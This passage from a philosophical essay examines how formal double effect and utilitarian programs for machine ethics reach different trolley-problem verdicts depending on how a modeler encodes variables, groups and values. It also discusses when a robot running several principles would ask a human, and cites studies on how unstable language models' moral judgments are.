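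The number of people in an event depends on how the modeler groups them. Suppose the modeler enters two people on the side track as one group and the five workmen as five groups of one. Throwing the switch causes one crash involving two people and prevents five possible crashes involving one person each. The rule compares the crash on the side track with each of the five separately, and forbids the act because 2 is greater than 1. If the modeler instead enters the workmen as one group, the rule compares 2 with 5 and permits the act. A utilitarian throws the switch under either grouping, because two deaths are better than five.

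Grouping can also hide a harm. If six people on the side track form six groups of one and the five workmen form one group, each crash on the side track involves fewer people than the crash on the main track. The rule then lets the agent kill six people to save five.

*A Declarative Modular Framework for Representing and Applying Ethical Principles* (Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia 2017) avoids both results by using a sum. This later program forbids an act if its total bad consequences outweigh its total good ones. But the printed rules count only events that the act causes, not those it prevents. If we transfer the 2015 scene unchanged, the crash with the one person is the only event with a value, so the total is −1 and the program forbids throwing the switch. To permit it, the modeler would need to add a good event that the act causes, such as the five walking away.

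Berreby and colleagues tested the later program on a doctor who must choose between three experimental treatments. Each has these results for 100 patients:

| Treatment | Cured | Killed | Unchanged | Cured minus killed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | 15 | 20 | 65 | −5 |
| Beta | 30 | 25 | 45 | 5 |
| Gamma | 50 | 30 | 20 | 20 |

With Gamma, 30 of the cured patients survive only because they receive organs from the 30 who die. Double effect forbids Alpha because it is disproportionate and Gamma because it uses deaths as a means. It therefore permits only Beta, whereas act utilitarianism permits only Gamma.

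They then changed the doctor's standard of value from helpfulness to respect for the right to life. An unchanged patient now counts as a good result, because the treatment has not killed him. Alpha therefore scores 15 + 65 − 20 = 60, and double effect permits it. The utilitarian choice also changes, from Gamma to Alpha, so the new standard does more than move the zero point. To isolate the effect of moving the zero point, we can return to the first standard and add 0.1 to every patient's score. The totals become 5, 15 and 30, so the utilitarian still chooses Gamma, but Alpha is no longer disproportionate.

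Bonnemains, Saurel and Tessier (2018) object in *Embedded ethics* that the 2015 test considers only numbers of people. They instead count one fact as proportional to another if it is less important than the other or about as important. The context and the agent determine how important a fact is. This relation can hold in only one direction. For example, it is proportionate to strike someone who is trying to kill you, but not to kill someone who has struck you.

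They also want the relation to be transitive, so that if A is proportional to B and B to C, then A is proportional to C. This does not fit well with reading "proportional to" as "close to". Suppose we measure importance in numbers and count a difference of 1 as close. A harm of 7 is then proportional to something of importance 6, and 6 is proportional to 5, so by transitivity 7 is proportional to 5. Enough of these steps make a harm of 100 proportional to a good of 5. A modeler who wants some leeway has to give up transitivity.

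### A brake on the trolley

None of these methods would notice that the harm was unnecessary. Suppose the bystander in Switch can also pull a brake, a3, which stops the trolley before it reaches anyone. The equations become:

- c1 := a1 (the one dies if the bystander throws the switch)
- c2 := ¬a1 × ¬a3 (the five die if he neither throws it nor brakes)

If the bystander throws the switch, c1 = 1 and c2 = 0. To find what this caused, HERA sets a1 to 0 and leaves a3 at 0, and in that case the five die. The act therefore still causes one death and five survivals, for a total of 4, and the other conditions hold as before. HERA permits the bystander to kill the workman even though he could brake harmlessly instead. It also permits braking, which has a total of 5. A utilitarian would require him to brake, because braking scores 1 + 5 = 6, throwing the switch 4 and refraining −4.

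Likewise, in self-defense, if the defender's survival is worth 2 and the attacker's death −1, a fatal blow scores 1 and passes the proportionality check, even if a shove would have stopped the attack without injuring anyone. In that case, HERA permits the excessive force that Aquinas called unlawful.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord appear to compare an act with doing nothing, which does not help, because throwing the switch is still better than doing nothing. Their fifth clause, which they do not formalize, comes closer. It requires the agent to wish that it did not have to act, which they gloss as "the action is unavoidable". But these are different requirements, since a bystander can regret having to turn the trolley and still overlook the brake. Berreby and colleagues explicitly treat double effect as a theory that judges each act without regard to the other options.

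The table compares the checks when the agent diverts the trolley. The column for Govindarajulu and Bringsjord assumes a comparison with doing nothing and counts each death once. The column for Berreby and colleagues uses the unprinted version of their 2015 rule.

| Case | Utilitarian | HERA | Govindarajulu and Bringsjord | Berreby and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One dies, five live | permitted | permitted | permitted | permitted |
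| One dies, one lives | permitted | forbidden | forbidden | permitted |
| Two die (one group), five live (five groups) | permitted | permitted | permitted | forbidden |
| Six die (six groups), five live (one group) | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden | permitted |
| 999 die, 1,000 live | permitted | permitted | permitted | permitted |
| One dies, five live, harmless brake available | forbidden | permitted | permitted | permitted |

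HERA's developers have written two other principles that do compare options. One of them, the Pareto principle, forbids throwing the switch here, since braking also saves the five and spares the workman. But if braking would bruise a passenger, it has a bad consequence that throwing the switch does not. Braking then no longer dominates, so the Pareto principle permits throwing the switch, even though that kills the workman and braking would only bruise a passenger.

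The other principle, which Lindner and colleagues name after Isaac Asimov, forbids a plan if its result includes any harm that another plan would avoid. If the harmless brake is available, the principle permits only braking. Without the brake, it forbids throwing the switch because refraining would spare the one person, and it forbids refraining because throwing the switch would spare the five. It applies to each harm separately, regardless of the consequences of avoiding that harm.

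### Should proportionality be a sum?

One argument for using a sum is that it makes precise a condition the tradition left vague. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes critics who complain that the proportionality condition requires little more than that the good outweigh the harm. A program needs a definition of "outweigh", and a sum at least lets people see the values behind the verdict and dispute them.

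A sum also leaves an agent more than one permissible choice. If proportionality required the best total, double effect would permit only acts that utilitarianism also permits. A sum is also faster to check. Lindner and colleagues prove that testing a plan against the Asimov-style principle is PSPACE-complete, because the program may have to search all possible plans for one that avoids the harm. They can check the sum for a given plan in polynomial time.

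A test based on the difference between good and harm also leaves out their ratio. Killing 999 people to save 1,000 leaves one more person alive, as does killing one to save two, but few people would call the reasons equally grave. A larger γ would not separate these cases, since the difference is 1 in both. A program could instead require a minimum ratio of good to harm, such as 2 to 1, but someone would have to choose the ratio.

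The sum also leaves out some relevant considerations. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Peter Cataldo finds five in the Catholic tradition: how bad the effect is, how far it depends on the act, how close it is to the act, how certain it is, and how strongly the agent is obliged to prevent it. HERA's utilities cover how bad an effect is, and the but-for test reduces dependence to yes or no, but certainty is missing. To distinguish an operation with a 1 percent risk of death from one that is sure to kill, the modeler would have to work out by hand a different utility for the same death in each case.

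The deeper objection is that no sum over a single act can tell us whether the harm was necessary. A comparative check could add this without requiring the best result. It might have two parts:

1. The act must improve on doing nothing by more than a set margin.
2. No other available act may achieve the same intended good with less harm, counting only alternatives that satisfy the rest of double effect.

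In Switch, if survivals are worth 0, throwing the switch improves on refraining by −1 − (−5) = 4. If the one's survival is worth +1 and the five's is worth +5, it improves by 4 − (−4) = 8. Either way, it passes if the required margin is 0. Refraining does not save the five, so it is not an alternative under the second part. Braking saves them and harms nobody, so throwing the switch is forbidden when the brake is available. It would be forbidden even if braking bruised a passenger, because a bruise is less harm than a death.

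The restriction on alternatives keeps the second part from requiring acts that double effect forbids. Suppose the side track holds two people, and the agent could instead push one man off a bridge to stop the trolley. A utilitarian must push, since that kills only one. Without the restriction, throwing the switch would be forbidden because pushing would be a less harmful way to save the five. Pushing would also be forbidden, by the ban on harmful means. The restriction excludes pushing from the comparison, so the agent may throw the switch.

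This check is still less demanding than Walzer's. Suppose the brake works too late to save one of the five, so that braking saves four and spares the workman. Braking does not achieve the same good as throwing the switch, so the second part of the check doesn't require it. Walzer holds that agents must give up some benefit to reduce the harm they cause, which would favor braking. A program could apply his view only if someone specified how much benefit to give up.

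A comparative check also depends on which options the modeler lists. Philosophers who discuss tactical bombing usually consider only whether to bomb. But the rules of war quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy require armies to give effective advance warning where circumstances permit, and to move civilians under their control away from military targets where feasible. If the model includes "warn, then bomb", and a warning would save civilians without protecting the target, the check forbids bombing without warning. If the modeler omits that option, bombing without warning can pass, because the program can't compare it with a less harmful way of destroying the target.

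## When a disagreement with utilitarianism comes from the model

Adding a brake to Switch changed the utilitarian verdict on throwing the switch but not HERA's double effect verdict. In most of the earlier reversals, the modeler split a variable or moved a value, and only the double effect verdict changed.

### Why splitting a variable can create a conflict

Two principles conflict over an act if one permits it and the other forbids it. Take a story with a fixed list of options, and two encodings of it. Suppose that under each option both encodings contain the same good and bad outcomes, with the same utilities, and that every other variable is worth 0 whether it is true or false. Then:

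1. An option's utilitarian score is the sum of the utilities of everything that holds under it. Variables worth 0 add nothing.
2. The outcomes that do add something are the same in both encodings, so each option has the same score in both.
3. The utilitarian verdict depends only on how the scores compare, so it is also the same in both.
4. If double effect permits the act under one encoding and forbids it under the other, it matches the utilitarian verdict once and contradicts it once. Exactly one of the two encodings produces a conflict.

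The double effect verdict can change while the utilitarian scores stay the same because the means condition depends on situations that no option produces. In Footbridge, HERA has to compute what would happen if the agent pushed the man and he did not die, a situation that no utilitarian score includes. Whether the modeler represents the impact and the death as one variable or two, the man dies under the same option and his death has the same utility. But removing the death prevents the rescue only if they are one variable.

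Adding detail to a model is not enough by itself to reverse HERA's verdict. In *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation*, Halpern calls an addition "conservative" if it keeps all the relations between the original variables. Setting an old variable by hand then affects the other old variables just as it did before, so every but-for result about them stands. If the new variable is worth 0 and the intentions do not change, HERA's verdict cannot change. To reverse it without touching the outcomes or the intentions, the modeler has to change an equation or attach a value to a different variable, as the smart home's developers did when they moved the −1 from the lights to the power. Under the wider definitions of causation, a conservative addition can be enough to reverse the verdict, as the missing rail in Gap showed.

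### Where the argument does not apply

Moving the **zero point** changes the utilities, so step 2 fails. When the utilities of the survivals in Switch drop to 0, throwing the switch still has the higher utilitarian score, but the argument above does not guarantee that. HERA's verdict reverses because two of its conditions compare a utility with 0.

The argument also assumes a fixed list of options. If the list includes a harmless brake, utilitarianism forbids throwing the switch, while HERA still permits it. The two conflict because the utilitarian verdict changes. The story determines whether there is a brake, so a modeler who leaves out one that the story includes has made a mistake.

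Step 4 assumes that double effect always returns "permitted" or "forbidden", but the verdict on refraining may be "not applicable". Utilitarianism forbids refraining in Switch, so the two principles conflict if HERA returns "permitted" and agree if it returns "forbidden". If it returns "not applicable", it is unclear whether they conflict.

### The verdicts side by side

The table collects results from the earlier cases. Each verdict is on the act that saves people or on the lie, except in the last two rows. The double effect column uses HERA's conditions unless the row names another test.

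| Case | Encoding or test | Utilitarian | Double effect | Conflict? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | survivals worth +1 and +5 | permitted | permitted | no |
| Switch | survivals worth 0 | permitted | forbidden | yes |
| Switch | five deaths depend on the refraining variable | permitted | forbidden | yes |
| Switch | harmless brake on the list of options | forbidden | permitted | yes |
| Switch | donated corneas added as a good outcome | permitted | forbidden | yes |
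| Switch, radio warning | deletion test, "the workman radios a warning" | permitted | forbidden | yes |
| Switch, radio warning | deletion test, "the control room receives a warning" | permitted | permitted | no |
| Footbridge | one variable for impact and death | permitted | forbidden | yes |
| Footbridge | two variables, −1 on the death only | permitted | permitted | no |
| Footbridge | two variables, −1 on each | permitted | forbidden | yes |
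| Loop | one variable for impact and death | permitted | forbidden | yes |
| Loop | two variables, −1 on the death only | permitted | permitted | no |
| Loop with two people side by side | but-for test | permitted | permitted | no |
| Loop with two people side by side | 2015 definition, counting parts of causes | permitted | forbidden | yes |
| Loop with a missing rail | 2005 definition, gap left out | permitted | permitted | no |
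| Loop with a missing rail | 2005 definition, gap included | permitted | forbidden | yes |
| Boat | published model | permitted | permitted | no |
| Care robot's lie | −1 on the false belief | permitted | forbidden | yes |
| Care robot's lie | −1 on the lie itself | permitted | forbidden | yes |
| Refraining in Switch | separate variable, in no equation | forbidden | disputed | depends on the reading |
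| Refraining in Switch | no separate variable | forbidden | forbidden | no |

The lie is the only case with more than one encoding in which every encoding gives a conflict.

### Robots that ask when their principles disagree

These differences matter most for a program that runs several principles at once. Lindner and colleagues expect more people to accept an act that satisfies several principles, and they want a robot to ask a human when its principles disagree. But the modeler's choice of variables can determine whether the robot asks. On the bridge, a robot with the merged model finds that utilitarianism permits pushing the man but double effect forbids it, so it asks. A robot with the split model finds that both permit pushing, so it may push him without consulting anyone. Failing to ask is the more serious error because someone could die, while an unnecessary question only causes a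 short delay.

Lindner and colleagues support running several principles by citing an experiment in which Kuhnert and colleagues tested whether people find a dilemma harder when the utilitarian and Pareto principles disagree about it. The principles agree about the boat case but disagree about Switch and about a dilemma in which doctors can save a woman's unborn triplets only by a treatment that kills her.

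Sixty people recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw the three dilemmas in pairs and judged which decision in each pair was harder, on the understanding that they should aim to save lives.

| Pair | Chose the first | Chose the second | Two-sided binomial test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pregnancy, Switch | 30 | 30 | not significant |
| Pregnancy, boat | 38 | 22 | p ≤ .05 |
| Switch, boat | 44 | 16 | p ≤ .001 |

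The choices fit the prediction. Participants also used a slider from 0 to 100 to rate the difficulty of the dilemma they had picked, and those ratings did not differ significantly within any pair. Lindner and colleagues nevertheless write that the two principles disagree in "exactly those cases" that people rate as difficult. That claim is too strong for an experiment with three dilemmas, because the principles agreed in only one of them. Kuhnert and colleagues modeled a second case of agreement, a hijacked airplane, but participants did not compare it with the others. The boat may have seemed easier because the biggest person was going to die anyway.

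The experiment is even weaker support for asking a human when double effect and utilitarianism disagree, because it did not test double effect. The Pareto principle, like utilitarianism, needs only the good and bad outcomes of each option, so splitting off a variable worth 0 does not affect it. A conflict between the Pareto principle and utilitarianism is therefore much less likely to come from the causal part of the encoding. This assumes that outcomes worth 0 are not bad, and Lindner and colleagues do count only outcomes worth less than 0 as bad. Kuhnert and colleagues' printed definition also counts outcomes worth 0, but this is probably a slip, because it would undo their own verdict on the boat if staying afloat is worth 0.

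HERA gives each principle its own formula. In *A causal modeler's guide to double effect reasoning*, Rothfus (2025) instead represents trolley problems as causal models with some additional structure, and treats consequentialist and double effect theories as supplying different inputs to one shared decision rule. The objection that consequentialists neglect causal structure, which people often base on trolley cases, then becomes a dispute about what should go into the rule. Someone faced with conflicting verdicts could look for the input that differs and argue about that. The encoding would still matter, because inputs that reflect causal structure depend on how the modeler has described it.

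### What makes one encoding better than another

A defender of these programs can reply that encodings are not arbitrary, because modelers who work separately sometimes arrive at the same equations. In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner model Switch with one action variable A, which is 1 if the agent pulls the lever and 0 otherwise. The five die if A is 0, and the one dies if A is 1. These equations are the same as HERA's, except that HERA has an extra variable for refraining.

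Some modeling choices also have recognizably bad consequences. Sarmiento and colleagues criticize models that build the killing of the one person into pulling the lever and the deaths of the five into doing nothing. Both options are then bad in themselves, before any causal test. Sarmiento and colleagues recommend having the actions affect the trolley's movement and letting the deaths follow from that.

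Halpern and Hitchcock propose more general criteria, including that different variables should not stand for logically related events. If one variable records that Martha says "hello" and another that she says it loudly, a program could set the first to 0 and the second to 1, which makes no sense. HERA's variables for throwing the switch and refraining from throwing it break this rule, because a program can set both to 0. Following the rule leads to a single action variable, as Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner use. This removes the conflict that arose when the five deaths depended on the refraining variable and settles the verdict on refraining.

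The same rule prevents a modeler from changing the verdict on the care robot's lie by splitting Mr. Smith's false belief into two variables, "he believes the robot will go to the junkyard" (worth 0) and "he believes this falsely" (worth −1). With that split, the first would motivate him and the second would look like a side effect. The split is illegitimate because the variables are logically related, since he cannot believe this falsely without believing it.

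A variable also needs values that distinguish the relevant possibilities. In one of Halpern and Hitchcock's examples, a sergeant and a major both order their soldiers to march. If the only values are "orders them to march" and "gives no order", the model cannot express the rule that the soldiers obey the major when the orders conflict. The merged variable in Footbridge has a similar defect. Setting it to 0 could mean that the trolley misses the man and the five die, or that it hits him, he survives, and the five live. This criterion therefore supports separate variables for the hit and the death. If −1 is then assigned to the death but not to the hit, HERA permits the push, which most people condemn. Halpern and Hitchcock's criteria help to choose the variables, but they do not determine whether being hit by a trolley is bad apart from the death it causes.

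Halpern and Hitchcock discuss a case that bears on Loop, in which an engineer diverts a train onto the left of two tracks that rejoin before the station. If the only variable besides the train's arrival is the position of the switch, diverting the train cannot be a cause of its arrival. If the model also records whether the right track is blocked, diverting the train can be a cause, because the train would not have arrived by the right track if that track had been blocked. They prefer "blocked" variables to "the train is on the left track" and "the train is on the right track", since a train cannot be on both. By that standard, the version of Loop that suited Kamm's account is suspect, because it has separate variables for a trolley from the front and a trolley from behind.

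Halpern and Hitchcock also recommend adding variables one at a time and checking whether the causal verdict changes. If it stops changing after some point, that is a strong reason to accept the model reached there. Halpern later proved that the verdict can keep changing. He starts with two unrelated events, A and B, that both occur. He then adds a variable X, whose actual value is 1, and a rule that B would not occur if A and X were both 0. The 2005 definition lets us suppose that X is 0, and B then depends on A, so A becomes a cause of B. Adding another variable that neutralizes X makes A a non-cause again. Repeating these two steps reverses the verdict any number of times, even though every addition is conservative.

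Suppose a bodyguard puts an antidote in someone's coffee when nobody has poisoned it. Each potential assassin we add to the model adds a poisoning that the antidote might have prevented. Halpern does not find this alarming, because the construction needs each new variable to take an abnormal value. If we consider only situations at least as normal as the actual one, and treat any departure of the new variables from their equations as abnormal, an event that is not a cause remains a non-cause however many variables we add. In a double effect program built this way, adding detail could turn a means into a side effect, but not the reverse.

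That stability has a drawback. Halpern and Hitchcock count moral rules among the norms that determine what is normal, and they cite an experiment in which people with different views on abortion disagreed about the cause of a miscarriage. If a program used such norms to determine whether a harm is a means, the modeler's moral opinion could affect the result of the causal test. Berreby and colleagues objected to the earliest trolley program for much the same reason. *Causes and Explanations* concedes that the choice of model is ultimately subjective and depends partly on the model's purpose, but holds that good guidelines should be possible.

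### Do people's judgments follow causal structure?

Experiments give another reason to think that modelers don't simply invent causal structure. Waldmann and Dieterich (2007), in *Throwing a Bomb on a Person Versus Throwing a Person on a Bomb*, compared acts that redirect a threat with acts that move the victims. In one story, a train is about to hit a bus with ten passengers. An employee could send the train onto a side track, where it would hit a bus with two passengers. In the other version, he could push the second bus onto the main track, where the train would hit it instead of the first. Similar pairs involved a bomb, a virus and a torpedo. Fifty-six students rated whether the person should act, from 1 (definitely not) to 6 (definitely yes). In all four pairs, they tended to favor redirecting the threat and oppose moving the victims, although the numbers harmed were the same.

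In a second experiment, with 123 students, the side track looped back to the main one, and only the bus with two passengers would stop the train.

| Version | The two passengers are | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|
| Train redirected to a side track | harmed as a side effect | 4.85 |
| Train redirected to a looping track | harmed as a means | 4.74 |
| Bus pushed in front of the train | harmed as a means | 3.73 |

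The first two ratings did not differ significantly, but the third was clearly lower than both. The students' judgments followed the causal structure, but what mattered was whether the act changed the path of the train or the path of the victims. When the act redirected the train, using the two passengers as a means made no detectable difference. This result fits poorly with double effect, and with HERA's verdict on Loop when a single variable represents both impact and death.

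Hauser and colleagues did find that people judged a loop case differently from a side effect case. Waldmann and Dieterich suspect that the instructions caused the difference, because they introduced the man on the loop as "a heavy object" that would slow the trolley. The rating scales also differ. Waldmann and Dieterich's participants said whether someone should act, which is not quite the same as whether acting is permissible.

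Judgments often carry over from one dilemma to another when people read the two in one order but not in the reverse order. Wiegmann and Waldmann (2014) attribute this to the dilemmas' causal structures and the evaluation each receives by default. *The role of causal representations in moral judgment*, a thesis from the University of Göttingen, reports that people can perceive a weaker causal connection between an action and a harm when intermediate steps separate them. A person who hears a story in more stages may therefore judge it differently, much as a program's output can change when a modeler splits a variable.

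### Checking a conflict across encodings

Since no criterion picks out a single encoding, a sensible precaution is to try several:

1. Write down the facts of the story, including the available options and who lives or dies under each.
2. Write several encodings that fit those facts. Split and merge the harmful event, try its negative value on each part, add and remove background details, and move the zero point.
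3. Discard any encoding that has a false equation or logically related variables, and record the reason.
4. Run both principles on the rest. Call a conflict real only if it appears under all of them. If it appears under some, identify the choice on which it depends.

The lie passes this check for the encodings considered here, so the robot has good reason to report a conflict. Footbridge does not pass, because the conflict depends on where the modeler puts the negative value. A robot could then ask whether the trolley hitting the man is bad apart from his death, which is a narrower and more useful question than "May I push him?" The same standard applies to agreement, so in Footbridge the split model's two verdicts of "permitted" are no better established than the merged model's conflict.

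Some philosophers will think the check too strict because it does not count the best-known conflict between double effect and utilitarianism as real. A defender of double effect who believes that the impact and the death are too close to separate could discard the split encoding at step 3, and the conflict would then remain. That is legitimate, but it relies on a criterion of closeness that nobody has stated precisely, and the check at least makes that reliance explicit.

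Changes that preserve a dilemma also need to be separated from changes that add to it. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) makes this distinction for prompts. Surface edits and changes in point of view should not affect a language model's verdict, but a narrator's admission of a pattern of bad behavior might reasonably change it. In the trolley encodings, recording a missing rail on a track that the trolley never reaches preserves the dilemma. Adding a stranger whose sight depends on the workman's corneas introduces a new good outcome, so a changed verdict may be a response to a different dilemma.

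A HERA robot could do part of the check using the probabilities it can attach to different models. Its belief that a principle permits an act is the total probability of the models in which the principle permits that act. Suppose a robot gives 0.5 each to the merged model of Footbridge and to the split model with −1 on the death. Its belief that pushing is permitted is then 1 under utilitarianism and 0.5 under double effect.

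The principles can conflict even when these totals match. In the example where a robot may bake a cake or kill three people, the robot starts with a belief of 0.5 that baking is permissible under utilitarianism, and the same under double effect. Utilitarianism permits baking in the two models where killing is bad, and double effect permits it in the two where cakes are good. They conflict if both things are bad, because baking is then the lesser evil, and if both are good, because killing is then the greater good. After the robot has seen someone praise a cake and someone condemn a killing, both beliefs rise to 0.8, and Lindner and colleagues say that the principles agree. But the two models in which they conflict over baking still have a combined probability of 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32. A robot that is meant to ask about disagreements should add up the probabilities of the models in which its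 principles disagree, rather than compare the totals for each principle.

It is also odd to assign a probability to an encoding. Halpern and Hitchcock suggest using probabilities for uncertainty about facts, such as whether smoking causes cancer, and evidence can reduce that uncertainty. A robot might learn from praise and blame whether people think being hit is bad in itself, but observing trolleys won't favor a model with one variable over a model with two when both predict the same events. The probabilities would also depend on how many variants the modeler wrote. If all models get equal weight, writing three versions of the split model instead of one would raise the probability that double effect permits pushing from 0.5 to 0.75. It is safer to leave the models unweighted and report whether they all give the same verdict. Lindner and colleagues apply their method only to uncertain utilities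 and leave uncertainty about causes and intentions to later work.

Language models could make it easy to produce many encodings. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, used a language model to extract dilemmas from classic literature and write each as a premise and two duties in logical form. A solver then checked whether the premise was compatible with either duty but not with both, and 156 of 185 candidates passed. Passing establishes that the duties conflict as written, but not that the formulas are faithful to the book. If the language model overlooked a compromise open to the characters, the solver could certify a conflict that the story does not contain.

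Other recent experiments vary the text a language model reads rather than the equations a program checks. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) placed irrelevant passages before moral scenarios, sometimes separated by the word "Later" to make them more remote, and found that the passages shifted the models' verdicts. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues trained a small language model by rewarding good moral arguments. Before training, reversing the order of the options changed its verdict on highly ambiguous dilemmas in 14.3 percent of cases, compared with 6.6 percent afterward. But its accuracy at identifying the morals of fables fell from 56.5 to 53.4 percent, and it remained about as likely to side with whoever was telling the story.

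A double effect verdict could also be both stable and mistaken. Making the gas in Foot's hospital case has the same causal structure as throwing the switch, so any encoding that permits throwing the switch also permits making the gas when the values match.
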